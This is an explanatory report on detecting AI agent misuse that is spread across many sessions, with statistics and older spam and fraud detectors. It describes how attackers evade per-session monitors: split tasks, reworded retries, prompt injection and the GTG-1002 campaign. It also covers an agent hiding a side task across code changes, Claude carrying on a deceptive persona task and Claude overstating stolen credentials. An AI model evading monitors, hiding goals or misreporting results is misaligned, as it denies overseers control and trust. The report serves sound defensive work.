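# Spotting attacks across many AI agent sessions that look harmless one by one

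## What a monitor misses when it reads one session at a time

Pooled monitoring of AI agents compares or combines records from many separate uses of an AI system to find misuse that no single use reveals. Researchers also call it stateful, cross-session or fleet-level monitoring. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step it takes in the record so far, then writes text or calls a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and the tool's output is added to the record. Companies that offer agents already check them for misuse, usually one conversation at a time. An attacker can evade this check by splitting a harmful job into pieces that look ordinary, or by spreading the job over many conversations and accounts.

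### Sessions, transcripts and scores

A session is one continuous run of an agent or chat. It has its own context (the text the model works from) and starts without memory of earlier runs. The transcript records the session's prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results. An account is the identity a customer uses to open sessions. One person can hold many accounts and open thousands of sessions from each. A campaign is a set of sessions that serve one attacker's goal, whether they come from one account or several.

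A per-session monitor judges each session using that session alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by how much of the transcript it receives, at which messages it runs, and how it turns what it receives into a suspicion score. The scorer is often a judge model, which is a language model used to decide whether a transcript is harmful. In the paper's set-up, the score runs from 1 to 10. The monitor flags a session when its score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, and the operator can then block the session or send it to a human reviewer.

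Reading one session at a time can work well. In one test transcript, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the resulting passwords, and emails out the stolen data at message 68. A monitor that sees the whole transcript has more than forty messages to stop the theft after the agent first commits to it.

If the same person uses one session for the email, another for the log-in and another for mailing a file, the monitor carries no score over from one session to the next. Isak and Dressman (2026) write in *Magnet* that the agent is stateless between conversations, "but the attacker is not". *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that unfold over several messages, sorts monitors by whether they cover a single turn, a full session or several linked sessions. Reading a full session exposes an attacker who escalates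 gradually within it, but not one who gives sub-goals to isolated sessions and combines the outputs elsewhere.

A monitor that scores each session from its transcript alone gives identical transcripts identical scores, however capable it is. If a network administrator and an attacker both ask an agent to list the machines on a network, in the same words, the monitor flags both or neither. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) call standard monitors "structurally blind" to misuse that shows only across accounts. This is true when an attack is split so that no single session shows signs of it. Real split attacks do leave signs in individual sessions, and a standard monitor in their tests still caught between a fifth and three quarters of them, depending on the test.

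### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Two measures recur in this field. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Some invented counts for one day of traffic:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall here is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Attacks are so rare that only about 7% of flagged sessions contain one, even though both rates sound respectable. For this reason, researchers often set the false positive rate at a level an operator could tolerate and then measure recall at that rate. Pramod and colleagues set the ceiling at 10%. On the counts above, that would allow 10,000 false alarms a day, which is generous for a live service.

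A monitor's recall depends on whether one counts sessions or campaigns. Suppose the 100 attack sessions make up ten campaigns of ten sessions each, and a monitor flags exactly one session in every campaign. Its recall is 10% by session and 100% by campaign. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught when the monitor refuses at least one harmful request in it, and they count false positives per harmless conversation. Their figures can't be compared with those from a study that counts differently.

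### Four patterns that appear only in aggregate

The simplest pattern is a harmful task split into ordinary parts. In an example from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), one session lists some files, a second reads a configuration file, a third summarises the credentials in it, and a fourth sends a "report" to an outside address. With neutral wording, each session could pass for routine engineering work, but together they leak a company's passwords. In what Azarafrooz calls a mosaic attack, someone asks hundreds of harmless questions, such as who reports to whom or how a database is laid out, until the answers add up to a map of the organisation that nobody would have provided in full. The attacker puts the map together, so it need not appear in any transcript.

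An attacker may instead try many variants of one request. After the model refuses, they might open a new session and present the request as a code review, then as a debugging exercise, then as homework from a second account. Each session contains one slightly odd request and perhaps a refusal, which is not unusual, but together the sessions are a search for wording that works. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a real case. An AI lab without permission to use Claude sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger operation.

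Some misuse consists entirely of permitted requests and is harmful because there are so many of them. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude supplied the conversation for more than 4,700 invented personas, who talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few sampled exchanges Claude's reasoning identified the harm, though it carried on regardless, so the description of the deception as "not visible from inside any exchange" is slightly too strong. Rewriting a single news story is also innocent, but a French advertising agency had Claude write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles.

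Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. When a competitor does this in bulk against the provider's terms, each request can look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a bland request for expert data analysis that becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. But volume is weak evidence by itself, because a class of students with the same homework also sends near-identical requests. Such similarity among unrelated or legitimate users, called benign coordination, is a constant source of false alarms for any detector that compares sessions.

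In the patterns so far, the attacker owns the sessions, but an outsider can also plant related instructions in many other people's agents. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts text in a web page, email or link and an agent that reads it treats it as an instruction. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a ready-made prompt that asked for a summary of the page and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some assistants now save notes between sessions, so the instruction can persist after the session ends. In any one person's assistant, this is a single saved preference for one vendor. The researchers noticed the trend by reviewing 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic, where they counted 50 such prompts from 31 real businesses.

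Zscaler, a security company, found a cruder scheme. A fake documentation page for a programming library contained instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, with payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the scam sites with 26 different models, and the agent paid with four of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Most monitors would probably miss a $3 purchase in the middle of a coding job, but payments to the same wallet in hundreds of unrelated sessions would be hard to dismiss.

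### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of a split task is GTG-1002, a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins.

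The attackers built a framework to control Claude. It split each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system, checking whether a password worked or extracting data, and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The framework tracked the attack's progress and gathered the results across sessions, so the sub-agents could work without being shown its wider purpose. But Claude also wrote running files for the operators that listed stolen credentials and the attack's progress, and a session that produced such a file presumably looked much more suspicious than a routine scan.

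Anthropic estimated from the tempo and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands per second" in the announcement and corrected it the next day.) Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

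Besides splitting up the attack, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting the model to take part, while Azarafrooz writes that the campaign got past safeguards primarily by splitting up the attack. The disagreement matters for pooled monitoring because a false cover story can also mislead a judge model, causing it to miss an attack even when it sees the whole thing. Giving it more sessions will not necessarily help.

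Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 operation because its activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them and notified the affected organisations, using Claude extensively to analyse the data. Brown and colleagues describe this as stitching evidence across separate agent sessions, which fits Anthropic's account. But Anthropic did not publish the evidence that different sessions or accounts belonged to the same actor, or a recall or false positive rate for whatever raised the alarm. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that investigators can reconstruct a split attack once something has drawn their attention, but very little evidence of how often an automatic detector would find one. That detection rate has since become more important, because Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the same operating model had spread to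 every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### Three possible adversaries

The attacker in GTG-1002 was the user. A hostile user controls both the prompts and the accounts, so the defender's main problem is working out which sessions share an owner.

When an outsider plants instructions, the accounts belong to unrelated people who have done nothing wrong. Knowing who owns the accounts helps little, and banning them would punish the victims. The link between the sessions is the planted text, or the place where the money or data ends up.

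The AI itself may also be the source of harm. AI control, a branch of safety research, develops measures meant to hold even if an AI is working against its developer. In this case, the developer already knows that one model produced all the sessions, but must work out whether small oddities in separate sessions serve a common goal. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a covert side task over a series of proposed code changes.

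They also argue that a monitor should judge what the agent does, regardless of where the idea came from. Their tests on prompt injection support this. Monitors that judged the agent's actions told attacks from harmless runs almost perfectly, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation did little better than chance. The advice seems right for a single session, but the origin of the harm matters again across sessions, because someone has to decide whether to group the records by account, by shared text or by model.

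## How weak signals add up across sessions

Once an operator has grouped sessions by account, shared text or model, a pooled monitor needs a rule for combining their scores. (Forming the groups is a separate and often harder problem.) The simplest rule is to add the scores. This works because a small, consistent excess adds up faster than random variation does.

### Adding up 36 sessions

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless sessions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for attack sessions follow the same curve shifted up by 0.5. This is a weak signal, because a random attack session scores higher than a random harmless one only 64% of the time.

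The operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to hold the false positive rate at 1%. An attack session must score more than 1.83 above the average for attack sessions to exceed that threshold, and about 3% do.

If a monitor adds up the scores of 36 sessions from one campaign, the total averages 36 × 0.5 = 18. The spread of the total grows more slowly than its average because high and low scores partly cancel. If the scores vary independently, the sum of n of them has a standard deviation of √n, which is 6 here, so the 1% threshold for the sum is 2.33 × 6, or about 14. The monitor misses the campaign only when the total falls more than 0.67 standard deviations below its average, so it catches the campaign about 75% of the time.

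Adding 108 unrelated harmless sessions to the group leaves the average total unchanged but adds noise. The standard deviation doubles to √144 = 12, the threshold doubles to 28, and the monitor catches only about 20% of such groups.

| Group | Average total | Standard deviation | 1% threshold | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attack session | 0.5 | 1 | 2.33 | 3% |
| 36 attack sessions | 18 | 6 | 14 | 75% |
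| 36 attack and 108 harmless sessions | 18 | 12 | 28 | 20% |

Leaving attack sessions out of a group hurts detection less than adding unrelated ones. A group with 18 of the 36 attack sessions and no others still gives a 42% chance of detection. On these numbers, an operator is better off with groups that miss half of a campaign than with groups that unrelated sessions make four times too big.

This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Benign coordination can make the scores of harmless sessions in one group rise and fall together. If every pair of scores in a group has a correlation of just 0.1, the sum of 36 scores has a standard deviation of 12.7 instead of 6. An operator who leaves the threshold at 14 will then flag 14% of harmless groups instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to restore the 1% rate cuts detection to 18%. Collecting more sessions barely helps, because at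 that correlation detection never rises above 23%, however large the group.

Adding up scores across sessions helps only if attack sessions tend to score at least slightly higher than harmless ones. If the two score alike, a sum over 36,000 sessions detects attacks no better than the score of a single session. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) tested running totals on a related problem, in which an attacker spreads planted instructions over the steps of a single agent run. There too, the totals helped only where the underlying detector already gave the attack steps slightly raised scores.

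### Few campaigns among many groups

Even if a test detects 75% of attack campaigns, most of its alarms can be false when campaigns are rare. Suppose an operator runs the 36-session test on 100,000 groups of sessions, of which 10 are campaigns. The test catches 7 or 8 of the campaigns. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless groups, which is about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

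The operator can cut false alarms to about one by lowering the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000. But this raises the threshold from 2.33 to 4.26 standard deviations, and the test then catches only about one of the ten campaigns. To catch 75% again, the test needs campaigns of about 98 sessions. That is less than three times as many sessions for a test a thousand times stricter, so the stricter test is a good choice if attackers run that many sessions and the groups stay clean. Otherwise, the operator needs to keep the original threshold and run a second check on the thousand groups it flags. A judge model could feasibly read those 36,000 transcripts, but a small team of people could not.

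### Evidence that arrives over time

Waiting for exactly 36 sessions wastes time when a campaign already looks bad after ten. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to test after every observation while still limiting the rate of false alarms.

His test keeps a running total of evidence. For each session, it divides the probability of the score under attack by its probability in a harmless session, then adds the logarithm of the result to the total. In the running example, this logarithm is 0.5 × score − 0.125, so a score of 1.2 adds 0.475 and a score of −0.4 subtracts 0.325. Attack sessions add 0.125 on average, and harmless ones subtract the same amount. The average gain under attack is D, the information gained per observation. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, calls it the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

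The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln(1/α), where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 1%, the threshold is ln(100), or about 4.6. A total of 4.6 means the scores so far are 100 times more probable under attack than under harmless use, and a harmless group has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching it. If the total gains D per observation, the average detection time is about ln(1/α)/D, which here is 4.6/0.125, or about 37 sessions. For a campaign that runs six sessions a week, D is 0.75 per week, so detection takes about six weeks.

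Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, gives a fuller version of the formula that also allows for missed campaigns. With a 1% miss rate it yields an average of 36 sessions, whereas a test of fixed size would need 87 for the same error rates. (The formula ignores the small amount by which the last session carries the total past the line, so real times run a little longer.)

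In this example D is half the square of the shift, so an attacker who halves the shift to 0.25 quadruples the wait, to about 147 sessions, or nearly six months at six a week. Khilar concludes that mimicry delays detection but does not prevent it, as long as some gap remains. A stronger signal makes the wait much shorter. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a model starts making things up, estimated a D of about 3.5 per token (roughly a word), so reaching the same 4.6 takes only 1.3 tokens.

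Wald's test assumes that a group is a campaign from its first session or not at all. That fits badly with an account that behaves for a year and then turns. After 200 harmless sessions its total would stand near −25, and it would take about 200 attack sessions just to climb back to zero. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, fixes this by never letting the total fall below zero:

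new total = max(0, old total + evidence from this session)

*SafeDream* (2026) applies the same rule to the turns of a single conversation, to catch users who escalate gradually.

A total that keeps restarting will eventually set off a false alarm in any harmless group, so the operator can no longer set the chance of ever having one. Instead, the operator sets γ, the average number of observations between false alarms. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), no test can have an average delay much below ln(γ)/D when γ is large. CUSUM reaches that limit, and *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that it has the shortest possible worst-case delay. If γ is 10,000 sessions, the delay in the running example is 9.2/0.125, or about 74 sessions. Base rates still matter, because 100,000 harmless groups each running six sessions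 a week would produce about 60 false alarms a week at that setting.

Khilar measured the effect of repeated testing on real chat traffic, looking for distillation campaigns spread over many accounts. A detector set to a nominal 1% false-alarm rate each week raised at least one alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs that contained no campaign. A stricter rule, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, moved the typical first detection of an undisguised campaign from week 1 to week 3. Much of that delay came from the limited history available, which meant one week could contribute at most about 2.24 towards the 4.6 needed for an alarm. When half of the attacker's queries were ordinary, detection under the stricter rule moved to week 15 on the data used to develop the detector. On later data held back for a final test, the typical run with this disguise had no alarm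 within 16 weeks.

### Knowing that a campaign exists without knowing who is in it

Without groups of sessions to test, the operator can only test the whole pool of scores. In the running example that is nearly hopeless, because an attacker would have to run 6,000 sessions to shift the sum of a million scores by three standard deviations, compared with 36 when the sessions are grouped. If the individual signals are rarer but stronger, another statistic works better than the sum.

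The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story. A young researcher runs 250 tests, finds 11 significant at the 5% level, and is delighted, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising, and called this higher criticism. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended it from the 5% level to a whole range of levels. At each level p, one computes

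√n × (share of scores significant at p − p) / √(p(1 − p))

and then takes the largest value. The operator need not know in advance how rare or how strong the attack is.

Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, of which 1,000 had a shift of about 2.04. Chance alone puts about 1,350 harmless scores above 3, give or take 37. Mixing in the 1,000 shifted scores raises the count to about 1,517, an excess of four and a half standard deviations, so the pool almost certainly contains attacks. But about eight in nine of those 1,517 sessions are harmless. Raising the cut-off to about 4.1 leaves some 43 sessions, roughly half of them attacks, and misses the other 979 attacks. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports a nearly identical simulation in which the higher criticism statistic clearly separated pools with hidden signals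 from pools without.

How strong must the signal be? Donoho and Jin describe a pool of n scores with two numbers. The share of attack scores is n^(−β), so a larger β means a rarer attack. The shift is √(2r ln n), so a larger r means a stronger one. As n grows, detection becomes possible when r exceeds a boundary ρ(β):

- ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

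The rarer the attack sessions are, the more each must stand out for a test to detect that any exist. Above the boundary, higher criticism almost surely detects their presence once n is large enough. Below it, every test fails, even one designed with full knowledge of the attack's rarity and strength.

Identifying the individual attack sessions requires a stronger signal, with r greater than β. In a million sessions, β = 3/4 corresponds to about 32 attack sessions. By the formulas, an operator can detect their presence once the shift passes about 2.6 standard deviations, but can reliably identify them only above about 4.6. Between those two values, the operator can know that a campaign is under way but have no defensible list of accounts to ban.

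These results are for very large n, and the n required can be impractically large. For one case that the theory counts as detectable (β = 1/2, r = 0.05), Donoho and Jin calculated that the expected signal with ten billion scores is 2.29, still below the 2.50 that pure noise typically reaches. The method also needs the attack to raise individual scores. Khilar tried higher criticism on per-account scores, against campaigns whose accounts each sent a normal number of queries. It caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks and raised false alarms in 7.5%. The accounts looked odd only in relation to each other, which separate per-account scores don't capture.

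### Slow password guessing at a national laboratory

*Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) describes a detector that first establishes that an attack is happening and then looks for the participants. It targets attackers who guess passwords over SSH, a protocol for logging in to computers remotely. Servers commonly block a machine after too many failed logins, so these attackers spread their guesses over hundreds of machines, each of which fails about as often as a legitimate user who forgets passwords.

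The data came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and covered 2005 to 2012, with 4,364 valid users and 12.9 million login attempts, of which 5.4 million used passwords. Javed and Paxson first removed the easy cases, which were machines that failed 20 or more times on one server within an hour without success. For the rest, they tracked failed logins per 100 attempts across the whole site. Counting in batches of 100 instead of by the hour keeps two failures in four attempts on a quiet night from looking as alarming as 25 in 50 during a busy hour.

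Legitimate users produced an average of 7 failed logins per batch, with a standard deviation of 4.24. It would be about 2.6 if logins failed independently. The spread is wider because people differ and because someone who has forgotten a password fails several times in a row. Javed and Paxson therefore fitted a beta-binomial distribution, which allows for the extra spread and avoids the mistake of leaving the threshold at 14.

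They wanted to catch a rise of 10 failures per batch. Following a standard rule of thumb, they subtracted the normal average plus half of that rise, so each batch added its failures minus 12 to a CUSUM total. An attack of the target size adds 5 per batch on average. The choice of alarm threshold then sets the balance between delay and false alarms. The laboratory saw about five batches a day, and at that rate their model gives:

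| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Batches to detect an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 days | 3 |
| 20 | 2 years | 5 |
| 30 | 55 years | 7 |
| 40 | 1,450 years | 9 |

Each step down the table makes false alarms about 26 times rarer and requires two more batches, because ln(γ)/D grows with the logarithm of γ. They chose 20, so detection took roughly a day and 50 guesses.

At that threshold the model gives one false alarm per 3,720 batches, which Javed and Paxson translate into two a year, or 16 over the whole period. This looks like a mistake, because 3,720 batches take about two years at five batches a day, so the model predicts around four false alarms over the period. When they ran the detector on data cleaned of attackers, it raised 12. Neighbouring batches are also probably not independent, and the normal failure rate drifted from year to year.

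An alarm showed that something was wrong at the site but not which machines were responsible. Javed and Paxson first removed the machine with the most failures and checked whether the alarm persisted. About three quarters of the time the alarm stopped, and they set those cases aside as the work of a single attacker. Next they ruled out every pairing of machine and username that had logged in successfully before, as well as attempts with a username one character off from one that had worked. They then searched the remaining machines by hand for "coordination glue", their term for groups that tried the same servers or usernames. They argue that some guesswork is almost unavoidable, since anyone who could identify the participants directly would not need the site-wide alarm.

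Over the eight years, the detector flagged 99 periods as distributed attacks, and nine were false alarms. In 62 of the 90 real attacks the machines shared a set of target servers, in 25 they all tried the username "root", and in three they had no visible link to each other. Javed and Paxson merged the 90 periods into 35 campaigns. They identified 9,306 attacking machines and misclassified 37 harmless ones. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory apparently never noticed one of them.

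The study has no recall figure because nobody had a full list of the attacks. Its count of misclassified machines relies on treating any machine that never logged in successfully as hostile. The signal was also cleaner than anything an agent monitor gets, because a failed login is a recorded fact, while a transcript's suspicion score is a judge model's estimate. Most of the campaigns did not strictly require pooling. All 35 would have escaped a detector on a single server, but counting each machine's hourly failures across the whole site would have caught a large fraction of them.

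Three campaigns would have escaped that count as well. In one, 1,734 machines targeted five servers for about a month, each making fewer than six attempts an hour. In another, 88 machines tried six usernames, all valid at the laboratory. Javed and Paxson checked the records of four other sites and found no sign of that attack.

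## How email, banking and social platforms catch coordinated abuse

Javed and Paxson searched by hand for links between the attacking machines. A service with hundreds of millions of users has to automate that search, which means choosing in advance something that attackers share and ordinary users mostly don't. Email providers have used the text of messages and the networks that accounts log in from. Social networks have used the timing and targets of likes and follows, and banks have used the places where customers spent money.

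### Counting copies of one email

Someone who receives a spam message can't see that a million other people received it too. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) lets mail systems detect this by pooling counts. According to Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses*, the project's official page, the idea came from Paul Vixie, and Vernon Schryver began similar filtering on a company firewall in 1997. Mail systems have used DCC itself since the winter of 2000–2001.

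For each incoming message, a mail system computes a checksum, a short number derived from the text, and reports it to a Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) server along with the number of recipients. The server adds the recipient count to its running total for that checksum and returns the total. If the total exceeds a threshold set by the mail system's operator, and the sender is not on the operator's list of approved bulk senders, the mail system can reject the message. The exchange takes two packets of about 150 bytes each, and the server stores only counts, not messages.

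An ordinary checksum changes completely when one letter changes, so a spammer could evade the count by greeting each recipient by name. DCC therefore relies mainly on fuzzy checksums, which ignore such variations. Rhyolite Software has revised them several times as spam evolved. Vipul's Razor, a similar system, builds signatures meant to catch spam that mutates. According to Egressif's guide to spam filtering, Razor returns a confidence from 0 to 100 for each part of a message, while DCC returns a count.

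A high count shows that a message is bulk mail but not that it is unwanted. Rhyolite Software's *DCC(8)*, the system's manual, lists order confirmations, mailing lists and even empty test messages among the legitimate mail with high counts. This is benign coordination, and DCC leaves each recipient to deal with it through a whitelist. Rhyolite Software also offers a rough estimate of recall: if 80% of all mail is spam and DCC flags 70% of mail, it catches 88% of spam. That works only if every flagged message is spam, which is hard to square with the manual's own list. (Filters that learn from examples have a further weakness, because spammers can feed them misleading ones.)

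### Hotmail accounts that shared networks

In the summer of 2007, spammers began using botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, to open millions of accounts at free email services and send a little spam from each. Blocking disreputable mail servers didn't help, since the spam came from Hotmail's or Yahoo's own servers. *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009) describes a two-stage system run on Hotmail's records.

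The first stage looks for bursts of sign-ups from one internet address. A running average predicts each day's number:

prediction = α × yesterday's count + (1 − α) × yesterday's prediction

An IP address becomes suspect when its daily sign-ups exceed the predicted number by more than twice the 99th percentile of daily sign-ups per address, and also by more than four times the prediction itself. The second threshold prevents false alarms at proxies, which are gateways that many people share. A proxy that normally produces 1,000 sign-ups a day can produce 1,500 without raising an alarm. Every account opened at a suspect address during the burst also becomes suspect. This stage flagged 21.2 million accounts in two months of data.

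Limiting sign-ups also makes the remaining accounts easier to find. A spammer with fewer accounts has to reuse them, and hijacked computers (bots) constantly go offline, so the spammer moves accounts from bot to bot. On an average day there were about 50 spam accounts for every bot. Two accounts from the same botnet therefore tend to share several login IP addresses, which is rare for two unrelated users.

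The second stage links two accounts if they have used the same addresses in at least two separate networks, such as those of two internet providers. Shared addresses within one provider count only once, because providers reassign addresses among their customers. Random graph theory explains why spam accounts stand out. Among 10,000 accounts, the largest connected group contains at most a few dozen if accounts average half a link each, but nearly 8,000 if they average two. Large groups start to form once the average exceeds one link, a threshold that botnet accounts pass and ordinary users stay far below.

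Spammers distribute their accounts in different ways, so no single rule for linking accounts works for all of them. Zhao and colleagues first linked accounts that shared at least two networks and extracted the connected groups. They then raised the minimum to three, four and so on, splitting the groups until each had fewer than 100 accounts. Some innocent people also form groups, such as travellers whose phones connect through the same series of networks. To remove them, the researchers kept only groups in which at least 80% of accounts sent more than three emails a day. Fewer than 10% of all Hotmail accounts sent that many.

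The data covered more than 500 million users in June 2007 and January 2008. The second stage found 11.3 million accounts in 53 groups, and the two stages together found more than 26 million. Complaints from other email services provided a list of known spammers to check the results against. Of the known spammers who had logged in from at least two networks, the second stage caught 77% in June and 86% in January. These recall figures exclude known spammers who used only one network, because the second stage could not have linked them.

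Zhao and colleagues estimated indirectly how many accounts were wrongly flagged. Nearly every group had usernames that followed a template, such as "w9168d4dc8c5c25f9", and 0.44% of the accounts in the groups didn't fit. They also looked for flagged accounts that predated the attack, which suggested an error of about 0.13%. They call the 0.44% a false positive rate, but it is a share of the flagged accounts rather than of the harmless ones. Applied to all 26 million flagged accounts, it comes to about 115,000 people, which would be only about 0.02% of Hotmail's harmless accounts.

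A spammer could escape the second stage by tying each account to a single network. Zhao and colleagues argued that this would be too expensive, since an account would sit idle whenever its bot went offline. That argument is weaker now that attackers can rent access to large pools of home internet connections.

### Accounts that act in step

On Facebook, sellers offered to inflate the popularity of companies' and organisations' Pages with fake Likes. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looked for "lockstep" behaviour, in which a group of at least n accounts likes the same m Pages, and the group's Likes for each Page all fall within a window of fixed length. The windows for different Pages can be months apart.

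Here are five invented accounts and the Pages they liked on one day:

| Account | Pages liked |
|---|---|
| A | P at 9:05, Q at 9:10, R at 14:00, S at 14:20 |
| B | P at 9:20, Q at 9:30, R at 14:10 |
| C | Q at 9:15, R at 14:30, S at 14:40 |
| D | P at 9:10, T at 11:00, U at 16:00 |
| E | R at 9:00, Q at 18:00, S at 20:00 |

With n = 3, m = 2 and a one-hour window, A, B and C are in lockstep because all three liked Q between 9:10 and 9:30, and R between 14:00 and 14:30. E also liked Q, R and S, but hours before or after the others.

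Nobody knows a fast way to find every such group in a graph with billions of Likes, so CopyCatch starts from thousands of randomly chosen Likes. For each one, it gathers the accounts that liked the same Page around the same time and checks which other Pages they have in common. It then adjusts the time windows to fit and repeats these steps a few times.

Beutel and colleagues kept Facebook's real limits secret but gave an example with 20 accounts, 5 Pages and one week. Suppose a seller with 1,000 accounts has 100 customers and wants every account to like every customer's Page, for a total of 100,000 Likes. The seller can safely use all 1,000 accounts on four Pages, but only 19 accounts on each of the other 96. That gives 4,000 + 1,824 = 5,824 Likes, and afterwards each Page can gain fewer than 20 a week. No limit on individual accounts could be this strict without annoying ordinary users.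 The calculation assumes that CopyCatch finds every lockstep group and that the seller fills orders one Page at a time. A cleverer seller could get more Likes, but how many more was an unsolved problem in graph theory when the paper came out.

Facebook had no reliable record of which Likes were fake, so investigators checked 22 randomly chosen clusters by hand. All 22 were deceitful, though with a sample that small, as many as one in eight clusters overall could still be innocent. Five of the 22 came from fake accounts, and the other 17 from real people's accounts that attackers had taken over, mostly through malicious browser extensions. Facebook removed some of the accounts' recent Likes and stopped them from liking Pages for a month.

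CopyCatch assumes that an account can perform each action only once, which is true of liking a Page but not of logging in or uploading photos. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, built a more general system called SynchroTrap. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a Page or an internet address, and happen within a set time of each other. The similarity of two accounts is

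matched actions ÷ (actions of the first + actions of the second − matched actions)

In the example, A and B have three matches within an hour, so their similarity is 3/(4 + 3 − 3) = 0.75. A and C also score 0.75, and B and C score 0.5. D scores at most 0.2 with any of the others, and E scores zero with all of them. If the threshold is 0.6, the system links A to B and A to C, which puts all three in one cluster even though B and C score below the threshold.

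Such chains can pull in innocent accounts, so Cao and colleagues discarded small clusters. Facebook's security team had found that nearly all accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious. In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with over two million accounts across Facebook and Instagram. Security staff inspected a random sample and confirmed at least 99% of the flagged accounts in each of the five applications. Recall is unknown, but about 1.9 million of the accounts had escaped Facebook's other detectors, which mostly looked for sudden changes in activity. (For two of the five applications, there were no earlier detectors to compare with.)

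Attackers could try to avoid detection by spreading their accounts' actions over time, but Cao and colleagues argue that this would cost them money. Attackers pay for machines by the hour or can lose them without warning, and their customers order a certain number of Likes by a deadline. The same reasoning applies to an AI campaign with a deadline, but a patient spy service may have no reason to hurry. Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one object without detection, however many the attacker owns. For one-hour windows over a week, the limit is about 2 × 10^49 accounts, which is too high to offer any protection in practice.

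### Groups with too many links

An attacker can also make accounts look less alike by adding unrelated Likes. If A and B each liked ten more Pages, with no overlap, their similarity would fall from 0.75 to 3/24, or about 0.13. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) calls such padding camouflage and proposes a score that padding can't lower. In its simplest form, the score for a group of accounts and Pages is the number of Likes inside the group divided by the number of accounts and Pages in it. Likes for Pages outside the group don't count. The full version can also give extra weight to accounts or Likes that look suspicious individually.

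To search for the group with the highest score, the algorithm starts with all the accounts and Pages and removes them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the highest score. The five accounts and six Pages above share 16 Likes, so their score is 16/11, or 1.45. Removing Pages T and U and then account D raises the score to 13/8, or 1.63. Every further removal lowers it, so the algorithm returns accounts A, B, C and E with Pages P, Q, R and S. Hooi and colleagues prove that it always finds a group with at least half the best possible score.

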